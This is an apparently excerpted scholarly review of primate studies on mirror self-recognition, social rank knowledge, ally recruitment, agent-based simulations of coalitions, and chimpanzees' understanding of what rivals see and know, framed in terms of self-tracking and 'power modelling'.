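In 2021, at Tsaobis Nature Park in Namibia, Ahmad and colleagues ran the first controlled mark test on wild animals. The two troops they tested, of 55 and 65 baboons, were used to people on foot. In May the researchers fixed a mirror about 50 centimetres square near a water point, low enough for a seated adult female to see her face in it, and in September they added another elsewhere. The baboons could come and go freely. From June an experimenter stood five to ten metres away and shone a red or green laser on them, moving the spot slowly so that the animals would notice it.

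The team carried out 361 tests on 112 animals under three conditions:

| Position of the mark | Mirror | Tests | Animals | Tests in which the baboon touched the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot, where the baboon could see it | No | 123 | 91 | 64.2% |
| Cheek or ear | No | 103 | 85 | 1 test (1.0%) |
| Cheek or ear | Yes | 135 | 51 | 1 test (0.7%) |

The first condition shows that the spot interested them. The median baboon touched it five times, and one touched it 57 times. The second condition shows that they could not feel the laser and seldom touched that part of the face by chance. If the baboons had responded to the spot in the mirror as often as to one on a hand or foot, they would have touched it in about 87 of the 135 mirror tests, but they did so in only one. Responses in the last two conditions varied too little for a statistical comparison, but the difference between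 1 in 103 and 1 in 135 is plainly no sign of recognition.

The baboons did learn something about the mirror. At first they threatened it, shook it and reached behind it, but these reactions faded. Some later sat at an angle to it and looked at the reflected landscape, turning round from time to time as if to compare it with the real one. Baboons looking into the mirror often startled when a more dominant animal approached from a distance, then checked over their shoulders. The observers did not record this systematically, and the baboons might have heard the other animal coming. But it fits what Gallup, who devised the mark test, saw in two macaques he kept with a mirror for 15 years. He says in Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections* that the macaques turned to face people whose reflections they saw, but never showed any sign of understanding their own.

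### Whether the baboons had a fair chance

Ahmad and her colleagues suggest that the baboons may have been too interested in the face in the mirror to respond to a spot of light on it, and that baboons that reach a mirror only now and then may take a long time to get used to it. Before a typical mirror test, the subject had spent a total of 15 minutes at the mirror, and the maximum was 200 minutes. Gallup's chimpanzees had about ten days before he marked them. Wild chimpanzees may need longer too, since one wild population showed no sign of self-recognition in three years with a large mirror. Gallup's macaques did not recognise themselves after 15 years with a mirror, which makes it less likely that more time by itself would have changed the baboons' result, though he had only two macaques and they are a different species.

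The baboons also chose whether to sit at the mirror. Males accounted for 112 of the 135 mirror tests in Namibia, and the subjects were younger and higher-ranking on average than those in the other conditions. This probably did not cause the failure, because males and younger animals touched the visible mark more readily than females and older ones did. But the shortage of females weakens the link with the playback studies in Botswana, where the listeners were females. Other playbacks at Moremi suggest that males also follow contests between other males, but the detailed evidence about families comes from females.

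The most serious weakness is that the team did not check whether a baboon in front of the mirror could see the laser spot on its own fur. The reflection may have been much dimmer than the spot itself. If the baboons could not see the spot, we can learn nothing about self-recognition from the 135 tests. However, the team also saw no baboon use the mirror to examine its own body, which apes do even when unmarked. Together with the many earlier failures by other monkeys, this makes it likely that wild baboons do not spontaneously recognise themselves.

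### Macaques that learned to pass

Some rhesus macaques, which belong to the same family of monkeys as baboons, have passed a mark test after training. The first claim of self-recognition in this species involved no such training. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* reported that monkeys with head implants for brain recordings examined themselves at a mirror. In *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, James Anderson and Gallup objected that the monkeys could feel the implants, that the researchers had not counted how often the monkeys touched them when looking elsewhere, and that the same monkeys failed an ordinary mark test. These objections are strong, so the implant study adds little evidence that rhesus macaques recognise themselves.

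In 2015 Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and their colleagues in Shanghai held macaques in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces and gave them food when they touched the spot. After 12 to 38 days of this training, five of seven monkeys passed a mark test with an odourless mark they could not feel. Gallup thought they were "merely doing what they were trained and forced to do over thousands of trials". That explains why they touched a mark on the face but, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, not why they also used mirrors to groom under their chins and look at their genitals, which nobody had rewarded them for.

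According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in *Monkeys that Use Mirrors* (2017), the team then changed its training to meet the criticism that the monkeys had learned a conditioned response. *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association* describes teaching macaques to touch a laser spot on a board beside them while their heads were held still in front of a mirror. The monkeys never practised on their own faces. All the trained monkeys then passed the mark test, whereas untrained ones did not use the mirror to inspect themselves. A Japanese laboratory reported a similar result with a single macaque in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*. For two weeks, an experimenter touched the monkey and moved its limbs in front of a mirror, and gave no food for self-directed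 behaviour. The monkey later touched a laser spot that it could see only in the mirror.

These results suggest that untrained monkeys may fail the mark test because they do not match the body they feel with the body they see in the mirror. The psychologist Robert Mitchell argues that passing takes both this ability and an understanding that things in a mirror correspond to real things. The Tsaobis baboons appear to have some of that understanding. Practice with the board, where the monkey must guide an arm it can feel towards a spot it sees only in reflection, might teach it to match what it feels with what it sees. The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* also suggests that animals may fail because they lack this link, not because they lack awareness of their own bodies. Nobody has trained baboons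 in this way, so whether they would pass is unknown.

### What a baboon knows about itself

Experiments show that baboons know quite a lot about themselves. In 1999 Cheney and Seyfarth waited until two females from different families were sitting together, then played them a recording of a fight between two other animals. If only one of the females had a relative in the fight, the other looked at her. If the fight was between a relative of each, the two females looked at each other, and in the following minutes the higher-ranking one was more likely to approach the other and take her place. To respond this way, each female had to connect the fight with both her neighbour's family and her own.

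In another experiment, published by Wittig, Seyfarth and Cheney in 2007, a female who had recently been threatened heard a friendly grunt from a close relative of the aggressor or, in the control, from a high-ranking female of another family. After the relative's grunt, she behaved less submissively towards the aggressor and that relative over the next hour, but her behaviour towards the rest of the aggressor's family did not change. So the victim kept track of who had threatened her and used her knowledge of how the two animals were related to update her own standing with each of them. This kind of self-tracking goes well beyond knowing how strong or hungry one is.

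The startled baboons at Tsaobis illustrate the same ability in front of a mirror. If the observers interpreted the scene correctly, a baboon saw a dominant animal in the reflection, realised it was approaching from behind, and responded as its subordinate. The baboon used the mirror to learn about its own social position but showed no sign of recognising its own face. Similarly, a person who sees her manager reflected in a shop window can know that she is the employee without looking at her own reflection.

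Seyfarth and Cheney (2000) argued in *Social awareness in monkeys* that monkeys who fail the mirror test behave as if each recognises its own unique place in its group, and they called this a "social self". They also claimed that monkeys "do not know what they know" and cannot become the object of their own attention. The mirror evidence does not establish either claim. Knowing what one knows is metacognition, which researchers test by other means, and the trained macaques that inspected their own bodies were attending to themselves in at least one sense.

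The baboon evidence therefore counts against the idea that an animal must recognise its own reflection before it can represent the ranks of others. It gives no reason to think that an animal could represent those ranks without self-tracking, because every listener in these experiments had a rank of her own and, in the 1999 and 2007 studies, acted on it. As for power modelling, the listeners recognised a change in the rank order and seemed to treat a change between families as more serious than one within a family. None of these studies recorded a baboon using what it had heard to improve its own position, except when a female displaced her neighbour in the 1999 study.

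## How monkeys choose allies, and whether simple rules would do

Baboons notice when two other animals reverse their ranks, but in the playback experiments they could do little with this information. A monkey that needs help in a fight can use such knowledge to choose which bystander to ask. Ideally, the bystander outranks the opponent. It should also be a closer friend of the monkey asking than of the opponent, or it may join the opponent. A monkey that made both comparisons would be using third-party knowledge to win, which comes close to power modelling.

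White-faced capuchins, small monkeys of Central America, choose allies in a way that is unusually easy to observe. *White-faced capuchin monkeys use both rank and relationship quality to recruit allies* (Kajokaite, Whalen and colleagues, 2019) describes how a capuchin in a fight asks a bystander for help by jerking its head towards the bystander and then back towards its opponent. Two allies may also press their cheeks together while they threaten a third animal, or line up on top of each other with their heads stacked. An observer can record which monkey was asked and which others were present.

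### Rules that pick the same ally

A monkey can choose a good ally without comparing potential allies with its opponent. Suppose the monkey ranked 8th in its group is fighting the monkey ranked 4th, while those ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th look on.

| Rule | Bystanders it allows | What the monkey must know |
|---|---|---|
| Ask anyone who outranks you | 1st, 3rd, 6th | Its own standing against each bystander |
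| Ask the highest-ranking animal present | 1st | One overall standing for each bystander |
| Ask anyone who outranks your opponent | 1st, 3rd | How each bystander stands against the opponent |

A monkey that asked the first animal for help would satisfy all three rules, but only the last rule requires it to relate a bystander to the opponent. The second is harder to classify. It requires the monkey to rank other animals, but the monkey could do that with a single label for each, such as how readily others give way to that animal.

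Joan Silk found in 1999 that male bonnet macaques consistently chose allies that outranked both themselves and their opponents. Range and Noë reported a similar pattern in young sooty mangabeys in 2005 and asked whether simple rules could explain it. *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights* (Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez, 2012) summarises their argument that the monkeys might just recruit animals ranked above themselves. This rule and third-party knowledge predict different choices when the opponent outranks the monkey asking for help and a bystander ranks between the two. A monkey following the rule should sometimes ask that bystander, which would be a poor ally because the opponent outranks it, while a monkey that compares the bystander with the opponent should not.

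Friendship gives a second way to tell the rules apart. A monkey looking for help might have two bystanders to choose from. The first is a good friend but is even closer to the monkey's opponent. The second is a slightly weaker friend but doesn't get on with the opponent. A monkey following the rule "ask your best friend" would ask the first, while one that also knows how each bystander gets on with its opponent should ask the second.

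### One set of capuchin fights, analysed twice

Perry, Barrett and Manson (2004), in *White-faced capuchin monkeys show triadic awareness in their choice of allies*, applied both comparisons to 110 fights in a group of 21 capuchins in Costa Rica. They compared the monkeys' choices with those of simulated monkeys that chose at random among the bystanders. The real monkeys favoured allies that outranked the opponent, but Perry and colleagues accepted that either of the simpler rank rules would explain this. Their evidence for third-party knowledge was that the monkeys favoured bystanders who were on better terms with them than with the opponent, and showed no preference for whichever bystander was their own best friend.

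Fifteen years later Susan Perry joined Kajokaite and colleagues in reanalysing the same fights. The original method could compare each rule only with random choice, and four rules had beaten it. The new one compared twelve models with each other, including models that combined rank and friendship. Each model gives every bystander a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the best-fitting model the score was

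S = 1.74R + 0.90Q − 0.57RQ

where R is the bystander's rank and Q is the quality of its relationship with the monkey asking, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The probability of asking a given bystander is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over everyone present. For two bystanders of average rank, one of them a standard deviation friendlier than the other, the odds of asking the friendlier one are e^0.90, or about 2.5 to 1. If both rank one standard deviation above average, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, and if both rank one below, they rise to 4.3 to 1. So friendship seems to matter most when the helpers on offer are weak, although the estimate of this interaction is too imprecise to exclude zero.

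The formula does not include the opponent. In 38 of the fights, the highest-ranking bystander was also the monkey's closest friend, and the monkey asked it for help 84 per cent of the time. In the other 72, the monkey asked the highest-ranking bystander in 58 per cent and its closest friend in 19 per cent. This probably explains the 2004 result. If monkeys care mostly about rank, and the highest-ranking bystander is often not the closest friend, a preference for friends will not show up until the analysis takes rank into account.

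Kajokaite and colleagues conclude that rules requiring third-party knowledge are "far less plausible" than rules that do not, but this holds only for some of those rules. Models in which a monkey considers only whether the bystander outranks the opponent, or whether the bystander is friendlier with the monkey than with the opponent, scored more than 23 points worse than the best model on a measure of how well a model would predict new choices. The model that used the *difference* between the two friendships scored only 4.2 points worse, with a standard error of 4.6. The fights therefore show that an observer can predict capuchins' choices about as well without assuming third-party knowledge, not that capuchins lack it. The fights could hardly have settled the question for rank, because subtracting the opponent's rank from every bystander's leaves the bystanders in the same order. A monkey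 that preferred the bystander with the largest rank advantage over the opponent would always favour the same animal as a monkey that preferred high rank.

Monkeys deciding whom to support also seem to go by rank and friendship. *Social Rank or Social Bonds* (Tai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 93 cases of support among 11 male Tibetan macaques in China. Males tended to side with the higher-ranking fighter and with the one they spent more time near. Neither preference requires them to know how the two fighters get on with anyone else.

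### Breaking up other animals' grooming

Monkeys and apes groom one another to build alliances, so a bystander might benefit from interrupting two others who are grooming. Mielke, Samuni and colleagues (2017), in *Bystanders intervene to impede grooming in Western chimpanzees and sooty mangabeys*, followed two chimpanzee communities and one mangabey group in Taï National Park, Ivory Coast. They compared 550 cases in which a bystander intervened in a grooming session with 20,656 in which a bystander did not. Mangabeys usually made one or both groomers leave, while chimpanzees usually joined in.

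The simplest explanation is that the bystander wants a good grooming partner for itself. It should then intervene more when one of the groomers ranks high, and afterwards groom that animal or its own friend. The other explanation is that it wants to prevent an alliance that could hurt it. It should then intervene more when the lower-ranking groomer is close to it in rank and might gain a powerful supporter. The results mostly favoured the second explanation. Bystanders intervened more when the lower-ranking groomer was close to them in rank, but the higher-ranking groomer's rank made no difference. They also intervened more when they were friends with either groomer, and across the three groups they showed no reliable preference for which one to groom afterwards. The mangabeys may be an exception, since 48 of 73 interveners groomed the one they were closer to.

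Even so, a bystander could manage most of this by knowing only its own relationships and interrupting its nearest rival and its friends. The exception is that bystanders intervened less often when the two groomers were already close friends, which requires knowing about the groomers' relationship. Mielke and colleagues take this to mean that bystanders try to stop new alliances and leave established ones alone. They found no sign that close friends were harder to separate, but they could not measure how far away each bystander was, so close friends may have groomed in quieter spots. The published statistics for this effect are also inconsistent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001, but its chi-squared value of 3.65 with one degree of freedom corresponds to about 0.056. If the chi-squared value is correct, the one result that depends on third-party knowledge is borderline.

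### Agents that keep no accounts

Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez approached the problem from the other side and built animals that had no third-party knowledge. Their computer program, GrooFiWorld, puts 30 simulated animals, or agents, on a flat surface and gives them turns. Each turn works roughly as follows:

1. The agent sees others up to 50 units away within a field of 90 degrees. If nobody is close, it moves or turns so as to stay with the group.
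2. If another agent is within 8 units, the program considers an attack. Every agent has a dominance value, which starts at 16 for females and 32 for males. The program runs imaginary fights between the two, which the designers call "mental battles", and the agent attacks only if it wins them. In a version with fierce aggression it must win about two, and in a version with mild aggression about one.
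3. If the agent expects to lose, it may groom the other instead. It does so more readily when its anxiety is high. Anxiety is a number that creeps up over time, rises after a fight, and falls when the agent grooms or receives grooming.
4. After a real fight the loser runs 2 units away, the winner chases it for 1 unit, and the program updates both dominance values.
5. Any agent within 10 units of the fight gets its next turn sooner.

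Hemelrijk's earlier models, on which this one builds, set the odds of winning by relative strength. If the two agents have values D₁ and D₂, the first wins with probability D₁/(D₁ + D₂). Afterwards its value changes by

(w − D₁/(D₁ + D₂)) × s

where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the other agent's value changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The step s is 0.8 for females in the fierce version and 0.08 in the mild one. If a female with a value of 20 beats one with a value of 10, as expected, 0.27 points change hands. If the weaker female wins, it is 0.53. Winners become more likely to attack and to win again, so in the fierce version the agents soon sort themselves into a steep hierarchy. With two imaginary fights to win, the female on 20 would attack the one on 10 in 44 per cent of encounters, and the reverse would happen in 11 per cent.

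None of these rules involves helping another agent. If agent C attacks B just after A did, the researchers count it as C supporting A, as a fieldworker would. They ran each version ten times, discarded the early part of every run, when the hierarchy was still settling, and compared the simulated females with published data on female monkeys. In a conservative coalition both partners outrank the target, in a revolutionary one the target outranks both partners, and in a bridging one the target ranks between them.

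| Pattern | Real monkeys | Fierce version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights that involve a coalition | 5% (9% counting vocal support) | 10% | 7% |
| Conservative coalitions | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| Bridging coalitions | 26% | 21% | 27% |
| Revolutionary coalitions | 4% | 8% | 44% |
| Supporter outranks both fighters | 84% | 67% | 24% |
| Supporter is friendlier with the animal it helps than with the target | 67% | 70% | 54% |

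The fierce version matches the monkeys' behavior well, including the two patterns in the bottom rows that researchers had taken as signs of third-party knowledge. The supporter usually outranks both fighters because a high-ranking agent risks little by attacking. The supporter is usually on better terms with the fighter it helps because agents that stay near each other groom each other more and also end up attacking the same victims.

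The agents also seemed to return favours. They gave more support to those that supported them, with an average correlation of 0.38 in the fierce version and 0.27 in the mild one. They groomed their supporters more and supported their groomers more. Part of the reciprocity in support arose when a victim fled from one attacker into the space of another, who chased it back. Such exchanges made up a quarter of all support in the fierce version, but the correlation remained when the researchers left them out.

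Fieldworkers often test for deliberate exchange by statistically removing the effects of rank and proximity. If animals still support those that support them, the fieldworkers conclude that the animals keep track of favours. The simulated agents passed this test, although they kept no record of favours. The statistical correction removes only linear effects, so it misses the feedback in which each fight changes who stands near whom, which changes the next fight. The researchers could remove the pattern only by changing the program. When agents met partners at random, the correlation for mutual support fell to 0.02 in the fierce version. When the researchers also shuffled the ranks after every turn, 94 per cent of the significant patterns disappeared.

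The simulation has weaknesses too. Its mild version, which is meant to resemble tolerant species, produced many revolutionary coalitions, but there is little comparable data on those species, so nobody can yet say whether this is realistic. Coalitions of more than two against one were much rarer in the simulation than in real groups. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez list 21 predictions and found existing data that supported four and contradicted two. Nobody had tested the rest. They also emphasise that they do not think primates are unintelligent. Still, the match in the fierce version is more impressive because they did not adjust the program to produce coalitions.

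### What observed coalitions can prove

Given the simulation, counts of who helps whom no longer support claims about power modelling. Some of the Arnhem evidence is of this kind. Yeroen and Nikkie spent much of their time within two metres of each other and usually took each other's side, but the simulated agents do the same without any alliance. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez also discuss researchers' claim that the Arnhem chimpanzees take revenge, which was based on their tendency to oppose those who opposed them. That pattern disappeared when others analysed the same data year by year or for each sex separately.

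Simple rules explain single events less well when those events depend on a signal or a change of partner. Agents in the simulation never ask for help, so it cannot explain why Yeroen held out a hand to Nikkie when Luit climbed towards Krom, or why a capuchin headflags at one bystander and not another. An agent also would not go and fetch its usual partner if that partner was out of range. The agents could pass for planners in Carlsmith's sense only in averages over thousands of turns.

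Some observations are also hard to explain by spacing alone. Japanese macaques that have just lost a fight often attack a third animal, and they prefer relatives of their attacker. *Acquisition and functional consequences of social knowledge in macaques* (Tiddi, Polizzi di Sorrentino and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this with more than 15,000 aggressive episodes in a captive group. Tiddi and colleagues favour the explanation that victims know about other animals' relationships, though they cannot completely rule out that victims attack these relatives because they tend to be nearby. They cite an earlier study of the same group, in which macaques were less likely to ask an opponent's relatives for help, even though those relatives were presumably close by. Victims seemed to know which animals spent time together rather than which were related, since kinship made no further difference once the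 analysis accounted for time spent together.

Experiments address the problem more directly because the researcher controls which event an animal hears and where it comes from. Nothing in the simulated agents could explain why the Budongo chimpanzees reacted differently to the same bark after fights with different opponents, or why baboons looked for less time at an apparent rank reversal when a third animal's grunt explained it. In *An understanding of third-party friendships in a tolerant macaque*, Whitehouse and Meunier (2020) used a similar method to test whether monkeys recognise friendships between others. They played simulated quarrels to 16 Tonkean macaques, a species with relaxed hierarchies, in 82 trials. When the listener was a friend of one of the quarrelling females, it looked towards the loudspeaker for 9.5 seconds if the two were also friends with each other and 4.3 seconds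 if they were not (p = 0.016). When the listener was not a friend of either, the difference was smaller and not significant, but that comparison included only nine macaques.

Whitehouse and Meunier themselves suggest a simpler rule. Popular animals tend to be friends with other popular animals, so a listener might remember only how central each female is to the group and pay attention when two central ones quarrel. As with the rule "ask the highest-ranking animal present", the listener would need to know one thing about each individual and nothing about pairs. A future test could rule this out by using friends and non-friends who are equally central. Claims that chimpanzees know what a rival can see face the same kind of objection.

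The experiments make it likely that several primates have third-party knowledge, but none of the playbacks required the listener to choose an ally. Whether primates use this knowledge to recruit allies has to be inferred from fights, and simpler rules describe those fights about as well.

These simpler rules still involve self-tracking. A monkey must know its own rank to ask for help from one that outranks it, and each agent in GrooFiWorld compares its dominance value with its neighbour's before every attack. When Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez replaced this comparison with a fixed rate of attack in the fierce version, the proportions of conservative, bridging and revolutionary coalitions changed. "Ask the highest-ranking animal present" is the only rule that requires no information about oneself, and it would work badly whenever that animal was the opponent's friend.

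## Subordinates that compete with dominants and hide from them

A subordinate that cannot win a fight or find an ally can still get food or a mate if the dominant animal does not notice. To do this on purpose, the subordinate needs some understanding of what the dominant can see and hear. Experimenters have tested for this understanding mainly by having chimpanzees compete over fruit.

### Food that only one chimpanzee can see

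Early laboratory tests suggested that chimpanzees understood little about what others see. In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over his head as from one who could see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague suspected that the task was the problem, because chimpanzees rarely tell one another where to find food but often compete for it.

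Their alternative appears in Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* ("conspecifics" are members of the same species). A subordinate and a dominant waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, where the experimenters placed two pieces of food. Both doors were raised slightly, so that each animal could look in and see the other looking. In the main test, both chimpanzees could see one piece, but a small barrier hid the other from the dominant. The doors then opened fully. Dominants took almost all the food they could see and reach, so the subordinate's best chance of getting food was the hidden piece. Subordinates took that piece much more often than the visible one.

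A subordinate could do this by watching where the dominant went and going the other way. The team therefore gave subordinates a small head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in. In some trials the team also closed the dominant's door, so subordinates could not watch the dominant at all. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. They did not treat food behind a transparent barrier as hidden, so they were not just attracted to food next to an object. In another control, only the dominant could see a piece of food, and subordinates chose at random, so the dominant's behaviour did not show them where the food was.

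The head start matters because other species that succeed without it fail when it is added. Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, ran the same contest with 11 tufted capuchins. When both monkeys entered at once, subordinates got 76.3 per cent of the hidden pieces and 2.7 per cent of the visible ones. Given a head start, they did not go to the hidden piece first, so they had probably been avoiding the dominant as it moved in the earlier test. Krachun (2009) reports a similar outcome for common marmosets, which preferred hidden food but did not show that they understood the barrier blocked the other animal's view.

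### A failed replication

Povinelli's laboratory in Louisiana could not reproduce the chimpanzee result. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (2002) describes eight experiments with seven chimpanzees, six of which served as subordinates. By the end of a trial, the subordinates had usually obtained more hidden than visible food, as before. But Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli argue that this means little, because once the dominant has taken the visible piece, only the hidden one is left. The relevant measure is which piece the subordinate goes for before the dominant enters, and in their first test with barriers the subordinates showed no preference (p > 0.78).

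Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also criticised how the original team had scored these first choices. Two experimenters had watched each chimpanzee and agreed, without video, on which piece it was heading for when it was halfway there. The Louisiana chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food on their way to the rival's door, so Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli counted reaches and touches instead and checked them against recordings.

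They proposed that subordinates learn to feed at the edges of a group, near walls and other structures, and to leave food in the open to dominants. To test this, they turned the barrier sideways so that it stood beside the food without hiding it. In one experiment, the subordinates tended to prefer the food beside this sideways barrier (p = 0.057), but showed no reliable preference for food that the barrier hid. The tendency did not appear when they repeated the experiment. Finally, they offered a single piece of food and timed how long the subordinate took to move it. The average times ranged from 63 to 82 seconds, and hiding the food from the dominant made no significant difference.

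Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) replied in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* that the Louisiana arena was too cramped. It measured 2.6 by 1.8 metres, compared with 3 by 3 metres in the original study, and the pieces of food lay closer together. A chimpanzee that can grab either piece quickly has little reason to work out which one the dominant can see. They tested a new set of chimpanzees, found the original preference when they used the original spacing, and showed that spacing affected how the animals competed.

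This is a good explanation, and some of the Louisiana data fit it, since subordinates got both pieces in 142 of 788 trials. But when Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli excluded every pair in which this happened, the remaining subordinates chose food behind the barrier 57.5 per cent of the time and food beside the sideways barrier 57.6 per cent. That comparison included only four animals, too few to settle the question. Call and Tomasello took part in both the original study and the successful repeat, so the repeat was not fully independent. The original result probably holds for contests in which a subordinate loses out by choosing wrongly.

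### What the dominant saw earlier

A dominant that saw someone hide food a minute ago is as dangerous as one that can see it now. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether subordinates take this into account. They hung up two cloth bags and put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of them, where the dominant could not see it at the moment of choice in any condition. The subordinate always watched the hiding and could see whether the dominant's door was open. The conditions differed only in what the dominant had seen:

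1. The dominant saw nothing, because its door was closed.
2. The dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, but its door was closed when the experimenters moved the fruit to the other bag.
3. In the control for each of these, the dominant watched everything.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings. Eight got more food when the dominant had seen nothing than when it had watched, and the ninth did equally well either way (p < 0.01). The result was the same when the dominant had missed the move. In some control trials subordinates sat in their own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the dominant's closed door, though they were free to take the fruit. Subordinates did not improve over the four sessions, so they were probably not learning the right response during the experiment. They also had not learned that uninformed dominants stay away, because dominants came in about as often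 in every condition.

In the second experiment, the experimenters hid fruit while a dominant watched, then closed its door. Over the next 90 seconds, they either left that dominant in place or lured it into the next cage and replaced it with one that had seen nothing. They then showed the subordinate which dominant it would face. Seven of eight subordinates got more food against the replacement, and the eighth did equally well against both (p < 0.01). So the subordinates kept track of which dominant had seen the fruit.

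The third experiment used two pieces of fruit, only one of which the dominant had seen the experimenters hide. Subordinates did not show the expected preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to a tactic the dominants had learned. In 34 per cent of trials, the dominant followed the subordinate to whichever bag it approached, which made the dominant's own knowledge irrelevant. This explanation is plausible but was offered after the fact, and the chimpanzees may simply have been unable to keep track of two events at once.

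### Rules about where a rival has looked

None of this necessarily involves thinking about what a rival knows. Cecilia Heyes, Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have argued that chimpanzees could get by with rules about observable behaviour. One such rule might be to leave food alone if a dominant has faced it in its present place. This explanation covers most of the 2001 results. When the fruit moved behind a closed door, the dominant had never faced it in its new place, so a subordinate following the rule could take it. To cover the trials in which the dominant was swapped, the rule needs only a small addition, that it applies to the particular animal that did the looking.

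Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, tried to separate the two explanations with a game. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a table with three buckets, and an experimenter put food into two of them. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, but the rival saw only one. The two then took turns choosing, and neither saw the other's first choice. If the rival went first, it would probably take the food it knew about, so the subject should avoid that bucket. If the subject went first, both pieces were still there and equally good. A chimpanzee following the rule about facing food should avoid the piece the rival had seen, whoever went first.

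Ten chimpanzees each played 12 rounds in each order.

| Bucket the subject chose | Subject went first | Rival went first |
|---|---|---|
| Food that both had seen | 58 | 43 |
| Food that only the subject had seen | 57 | 62 |
| Empty | 5 | 15 |

Subjects showed no preference when they went first, which contradicts the rule. When they went second, they chose the rival's piece less often, but still in more than a third of rounds, even though the rival had probably already taken it. In the published comparison, they chose the secret piece 50 per cent of the time when they went first and 59 per cent when they went second (p = 0.007), but these figures match the counts only if one leaves out the rounds in which the chimpanzee picked the empty bucket. Across all 120 rounds in each condition, choices of the secret piece rose only from 57 to 62. Kaminski and colleagues point out that the game also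 required memory and self-restraint, because the buckets hid the food.

Unlike the chimpanzees, adult humans who went first in the game took the piece the rival knew about and came back on the next turn for the one only they had seen. This requires planning a later move around what the rival will do in between. Six-year-old children began to do this with practice.

A sceptic can replace the old rule with a new one, such as "a rival will go to the last place where it faced food". That rule fits the results of the game and predicts the rival's behaviour without referring to what the rival knows. Kaminski and colleagues think a single rule of this kind is unlikely to explain so many different results. Heyes proposed a cleaner test, in which an animal would have to use its own experience of a barrier to judge what others can see through it. Karg and colleagues (2015) later ran a version with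 chimpanzees.

This dispute matters less for the study of power than it might seem, because a subordinate using the new rule still represents which rival will go where and can exploit that. But the rule is inflexible and would fail whenever a rival learned about the food in another way, such as by smell or from a companion.

### Ignorance and false belief

Knowing that a rival has not seen something is easier than knowing that it believes something false. In a second game, an experimenter put banana into one of three buckets while two chimpanzees, a subject and its rival, watched. She then either lifted the banana out and put it back or moved it to another bucket, with or without the rival watching. The rival always chose first. Instead of gambling on the banana, the subject could take a less attractive piece of apple from its own bucket.

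If the rival missed the second step and the experimenter had moved the banana, the rival would look in the wrong bucket, so the banana should still be there. If she had only lifted it and put it back, the rival would still know where it was and would probably have taken it. Six-year-olds went for the good reward more often after a move than after a lift. The eight chimpanzees chose the banana's bucket more often when the rival had missed the second step (p = 0.006), whether or not the banana had moved.

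The subordinates seem to have treated a rival that missed the food being handled as if it no longer knew where the food was, even though the handling had not changed the food's location. A rule such as "the rival is a threat only if it saw the last thing that happened to the food" would produce the same choices, which somewhat weakens the case that chimpanzees understand knowledge in the human sense. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others perceive and want, but that there was not yet evidence that they understand false beliefs.

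Later eye-tracking studies have had more positive results. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes short films in which an actor searched for an object that had been moved while he was away. The apes tended to look first at the place where he wrongly believed it to be. Kano's team found the same in a 2019 study that also drew on the apes' own experience, and Discover Wildlife reports that he thinks humans may not be the only animals that see "mind" in another. Sceptics reply that apes may have learned that people return to where they last saw something. No looking test shows that an ape can use a rival's mistaken belief to get food, as the apes had to do in the 2008 game. The two sets of results are compatible if apes can anticipate an action but cannot plan around it.

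In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that, in a cooperative task, three bonobos pointed to hidden food more readily when their human partner had not seen where it was. This counts against the idea that apes track others' knowledge only when competing, though the study tested just three animals, all used to living with people.

### Field records of deception

Fieldworkers had described apes and monkeys misleading one another long before these experiments. In the 1980s Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne asked other primatologists for their observations, and in 1990 they published a database of them. They defined tactical deception as using a normal act in an unusual context, in a way that misleads another animal and benefits the actor. The definition doesn't require the animal to intend to deceive, so in principle it could cover a game-playing program that misleads other players.

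One of the best-known cases of apparent deception comes from chacma baboons in South Africa. A juvenile named Paul came upon an adult female, Mel, who was digging up an underground stem. Paul looked around and screamed, as young baboons do when an adult attacks them. His mother, who outranked Mel, ran up and chased her away, and Paul ate the stem. If he planned this, he used his mother's rank to get what he could not take himself, which would be sophisticated power modelling. He would have needed to know two things about himself, that he was weaker than Mel and that his scream would bring help. But he could have learned this from one occasion when Mel really did threaten him and his mother's arrival left the food free.

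Hans Kummer described a female hamadryas baboon that spent about 20 minutes shifting roughly two metres, while seated, to a spot behind a rock where she could groom a young male. Her leader would not have tolerated the grooming. From where he rested, he could see her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. If she did this deliberately, she had to represent the leader's line of sight and where her own arms were in relation to it, but she did not need to know what she looked like in a mirror.

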